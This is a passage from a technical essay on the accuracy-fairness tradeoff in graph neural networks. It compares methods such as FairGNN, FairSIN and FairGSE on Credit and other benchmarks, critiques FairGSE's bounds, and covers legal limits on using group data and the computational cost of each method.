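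On Sport, the GCN had an accuracy of 95.16% and a parity gap of 81.13 points, and FairGNN had 94.53% and 78.49 points. No model with FairGNN's accuracy could have a gap below about 75 points, so the adversary could do almost nothing more to narrow the gap without a much larger loss of accuracy. Qian and colleagues' rule for choosing an epoch also prevented such a loss, because it discards epochs with less than 90% of the best accuracy. On Sport that cutoff is about 86%, and a model with that accuracy must have a gap of at least about 57 points.

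The MLP had a much smaller gap, 30.44 points, but only because it often couldn't tell from the players' tweets which of the two sports they played. Its accuracy was 66.92%. The GCN does much better because about 95% of the edges on Sport join players of the same sport.

### What parity costs an imperfect model

When a model is unsure about many people, narrowing the parity gap can reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and the model approves A more often. It correctly estimates that each of ten approved applicants in A has a 55% chance of repaying. On average, approving all ten produces 4.5 wrong decisions, and rejecting them produces 5.5. Rejecting them therefore narrows the gap by 10 points and lowers accuracy by an average of half a point. If the model were rightly certain that all ten would repay, rejecting them would add ten mistakes and lower accuracy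 by 5 points.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows both situations. They predicted which American adults earned at least $50,000 a year, using census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. An ordinary network had an error rate of 15.7% and a parity gap of 18.9 points. Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 cut the gap to 3.2 points, while the error rate rose only to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 cut the gap by another 0.4 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

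The ordinary network's error rates for men and women added up to 27.5%, more than the 19.7% minimum for perfect parity. The theorem therefore did not require any loss of accuracy, and the loss that did occur came from the model and its training. A second theorem gives conditions under which similar representations also bring the groups' error rates closer together. In this experiment, though, the difference between the error rates fell only from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight.

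### Equal opportunity and the perfect classifier

A perfect classifier accepts everyone whose true label is positive, so its true positive rate is 100% in both groups and its equal opportunity gap is zero. No theorem of the kind above can therefore exist for equal opportunity.

On Sport, the GCN's equal opportunity gap was 3.5 points, although its parity gap was 81 points. The less accurate MLP had a smaller parity gap but a larger equal opportunity gap, 9.0 points.

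An imperfect classifier may still have to lose accuracy to reach parity. In the bank's original decisions, the model approved 45 of the 60 good applicants in A (75%) and 28 of the 40 in B (70%). If better data let the bank find two more good applicants in B, it would close the gap and make fewer mistakes. Without better data, it could close the gap by turning down three more good applicants in A, which would lower accuracy.

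The two measures can also conflict. A bank with perfect information that approves 50 people from each group has no parity gap, but it approves 50 of the 60 good applicants in A and all 40 in B, which is an equal opportunity gap of 17 points. Approving 60 from each group closes both gaps with the fewest possible mistakes, all of them false approvals in B. When base rates differ, approving more people is the most accurate way to satisfy both measures.

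### Better accuracy and a smaller gap at once

Several papers report methods that improved both accuracy and fairness. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the starting model was not the best available. On Bail, GMMD-S was more accurate than a GCN and had a much smaller parity gap, according to *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*. But the MLP in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues did better than GMMD-S on both measures.

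The two papers' runs are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that the GCN was a weak starting point because it gives each defendant's own features much less weight than GMMD does. Improving a weak backbone can raise accuracy and narrow the gap even without a fairness term.

Comparing a fair model with the same model minus its fairness term avoids this problem. Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with APPNP in this way and found FairProp slightly less accurate on all four node classification datasets. They acknowledge that fairness reduces accuracy when the sensitive attribute is correlated with the target. A paper that reports gains in both fairness and accuracy should also include an MLP and the strongest unconstrained GNN as baselines, or readers can't tell whether the fairness method or the new architecture produced the gains.

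### Approving everyone

A model that gives everyone the same label, positive or negative, has no parity gap and no equal opportunity gap, but its error is far above the minimum that parity requires. On Credit, approving everyone gives error rates of 22% and 27%, a total of 49%, while the minimum total is 5.6%.

The stricter measure called equalised odds also compares false positive rates, but it wouldn't expose the problem, because both groups' rates are 100%. Zhao and Gordon describe two other measures that would show a difference. Accuracy parity compares the groups' error rates, and predictive rate parity compares how often positive predictions are right. For a model that approves everyone, both differences equal the difference in base rates, which is only 5.6 points on Credit. The overall false positive rate is a much clearer warning.

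Ye and colleagues measured that rate in November 2025. The table shows some of their results on Credit, in percent and percentage points. FairGP is a graph transformer that splits the graph into parts, and DAB-GNN learns separate representations for different sources of bias.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.7 | 46.0 | 14.6 |
| EDITS | 73.4 | 42.7 | 11.5 |
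| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 84.7 | 0.7 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 41.5 | 5.1 |

The three methods with gaps below 2 points mislabel more than three quarters of the actual negatives. The label counts in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues indicate that a positive label means the client paid, so FairSIN predicts that nearly everyone paid. Ye and colleagues instead describe it as classifying nearly all customers as defaulters. In a test set of 7,500 clients, FairSIN would identify about four of some 1,660 defaulters.

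### FairGSE

The method that Ye and colleagues propose, FairGSE, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every existing edge and trains a GCN at the same time. It chooses the weights to raise a quantity called two-dimensional structural entropy:

H = Σ (v_g/v) · (entropy of the degrees within group g) + Σ (c_g/v) · log₂(v/v_g)

Both sums run over the groups. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, v_g is the sum of the degrees in group g, v is the sum of all degrees in the graph, and c_g is the total weight of the edges that leave group g. The first sum is larger when nodes in the same group have similar degrees, and the second is larger when edges between groups carry more of the weight.

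For example, a graph might have four people in two groups of two. If an edge joins the two members of each group, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0, so H = 1. If the two edges run between the groups instead, the second sum is also 1, so H = 2.

A contrastive loss discourages large changes to the graph by making each person's representation on the reweighted graph similar to their representation on a reference graph, which starts as the original. After every epoch, the reference graph moves 0.01% of the way towards the learned one, so even after 1,000 epochs about 90% of each edge weight would still come from the original graph. The classifier makes its predictions on the reference graph, so most of the effect must come through the GCN's weights, which both graphs share. The printed training objective has the wrong sign on the entropy term, so minimising it as written would lower H.

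Ye and colleagues support the method with bounds on fairness and on false positives. They show that, for n people, the parity gap is at most √(2(H_max − H)), where H_max is log₂ n plus the entropy of the group shares. But H can never exceed log₂ n. In the four-person example, H_max is 3 and H is at most 2, so the bound is at least 1.41, although the gap can't exceed 1. On Credit, the bound can't drop below about 0.93.

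The bound on false positives is meant to hold for any classifier trained on the representations, but it depends only on the graph and the share of negative labels. A classifier that approves everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on every graph, so no such bound can rule it out.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. On Credit, the full method cut the GCN's parity gap from 14.6 to 5.1 points and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. The fall in the false positive rate from 46.0% to 41.5% is less certain, since the GCN's rate varied by 11 points between runs. Removing the component that learns edge weights made the false positive rate much higher, although the group gaps stayed small.

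Ye and colleagues also state that FairGSE reduces false positives by 39% compared with leading fair GNNs. That figure matches only the comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n, where FairGSE's false positive rate was 18.5% and FairVGNN's was 30.4%. FairGP had 19.0% and FairGNN 19.1% there, so FairGSE's advantage over the best competitors is negligible.

### Who must disclose their group, and when

The methods also differ in when they need to know people's groups. A penalty needs them during training for the people it covers, and FairGNN can work with the disclosed groups of a few hundred people. FMP, GMMD and FairProp also need every person's group whenever they make predictions.

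| Method | Groups used in training | Groups needed for a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity or MMD penalty | Everyone in the penalty | None |
| FairDrop | People at both ends of each edge | None |
| EDITS | Everyone, while it edits the graph | None on the edited graph |
| FairSIN | Everyone | None |
| FairGAT | Everyone | Everyone |
| FMP, GMMD, FairProp | Everyone | Everyone |

Guessing missing groups at prediction time weakens the correction. Suppose two equal groups have average scores that differ by D, and a share e of each group gets the wrong guess, regardless of score. The averages of the guessed groups differ by only (1 − 2e)D, so a FairProp-style shift is too small, and it also moves the misclassified people in the wrong direction. The remaining difference between the true groups is

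D · (1 − (1 − 2e)²)

If 10% of the guessed group labels are wrong, 36% of the difference between the true groups' averages remains. The guessed groups would have equal averages, so someone checking the model with the same guesses would see no gap.

The law treats the two uses of group data differently. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders from considering sex, race and several other characteristics when they evaluate creditworthiness. A shift that raises or lowers an applicant's score because of their sex appears to do that, even if its purpose is parity. A penalty uses group data to build the model but not to make individual decisions, and it is less clear whether the rule permits this. The regulation also generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring of home loans, so many lenders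 wouldn't have the data for either method.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 10 allows providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A model trained with a fairness penalty fits these rules more easily than one that needs everyone's ethnic origin for each new prediction. Gender and age are not in the specially protected category, but general data protection law still covers them.

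### The added computation

An APPNP propagation step takes time proportional to (m + n)·d, where n is the number of nodes, m the number of edges and d the number of scores per node. The table shows what each method adds, leaving out constant factors. The entries for the penalties follow from their definitions, and the other entries are formulas from the papers.

| Method | Added work | When |
|---|---|---|
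| Parity penalty | n | Each training step |
| MMD penalty | n²·d | Each training step |
| FMP | n·d | Each layer, in training and prediction |
| FairProp | n·d | Each layer, in training and prediction |
| GMMD | n²·d | Each layer, in training and prediction |
| GMMD-S | n_A·n_B·d | Each layer, in training and prediction |

Jiang and colleagues consider the computation FMP adds negligible because real graphs have far more edges than nodes. On Pokec-z, a propagation step combines about 1.3 million pairs of nodes, counting each edge in both directions and each node with itself. The graph has 67,797 nodes, so a correction with one operation per node adds about 5%, compared with about 1% on Credit. FMP does several such operations per layer, so its real overhead is a few times larger. Computing the gradient of the predicted probabilities directly would take much longer, in time proportional to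 n²·d, so FMP uses a simplified formula. FairProp also only needs to store one average per group and score.

GMMD compares every pair of people, which on Pokec-z means 4.6 billion kernel values per layer, about 3,500 times the number of pairs in a propagation step. Sampling greatly reduces this number, but the fairness term can still require a lot of computation. If the sample of 6,000 people on Credit is the total for both groups, each layer still computes 36 million kernel values, about 12 times the number of pairs in the propagation step. An MMD penalty computes as many kernel values for a sample of the same size, but only once per training step, and a model trained with it needs no extra computation to make predictions.

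Computing FairGSE's entropy requires only the node degrees and the total weight of the edges between groups, so it takes little compute. Its contrastive loss compares each node's representation with every other node's, which again takes n² comparisons unless the implementation uses batches.

Tuning can take more computation than any of these corrections, except GMMD's on large graphs. Testing ten penalty weights with five random seeds each takes 50 training runs. FairProp with exactly equal averages has no fairness weight to tune, so it takes five runs, one per seed.
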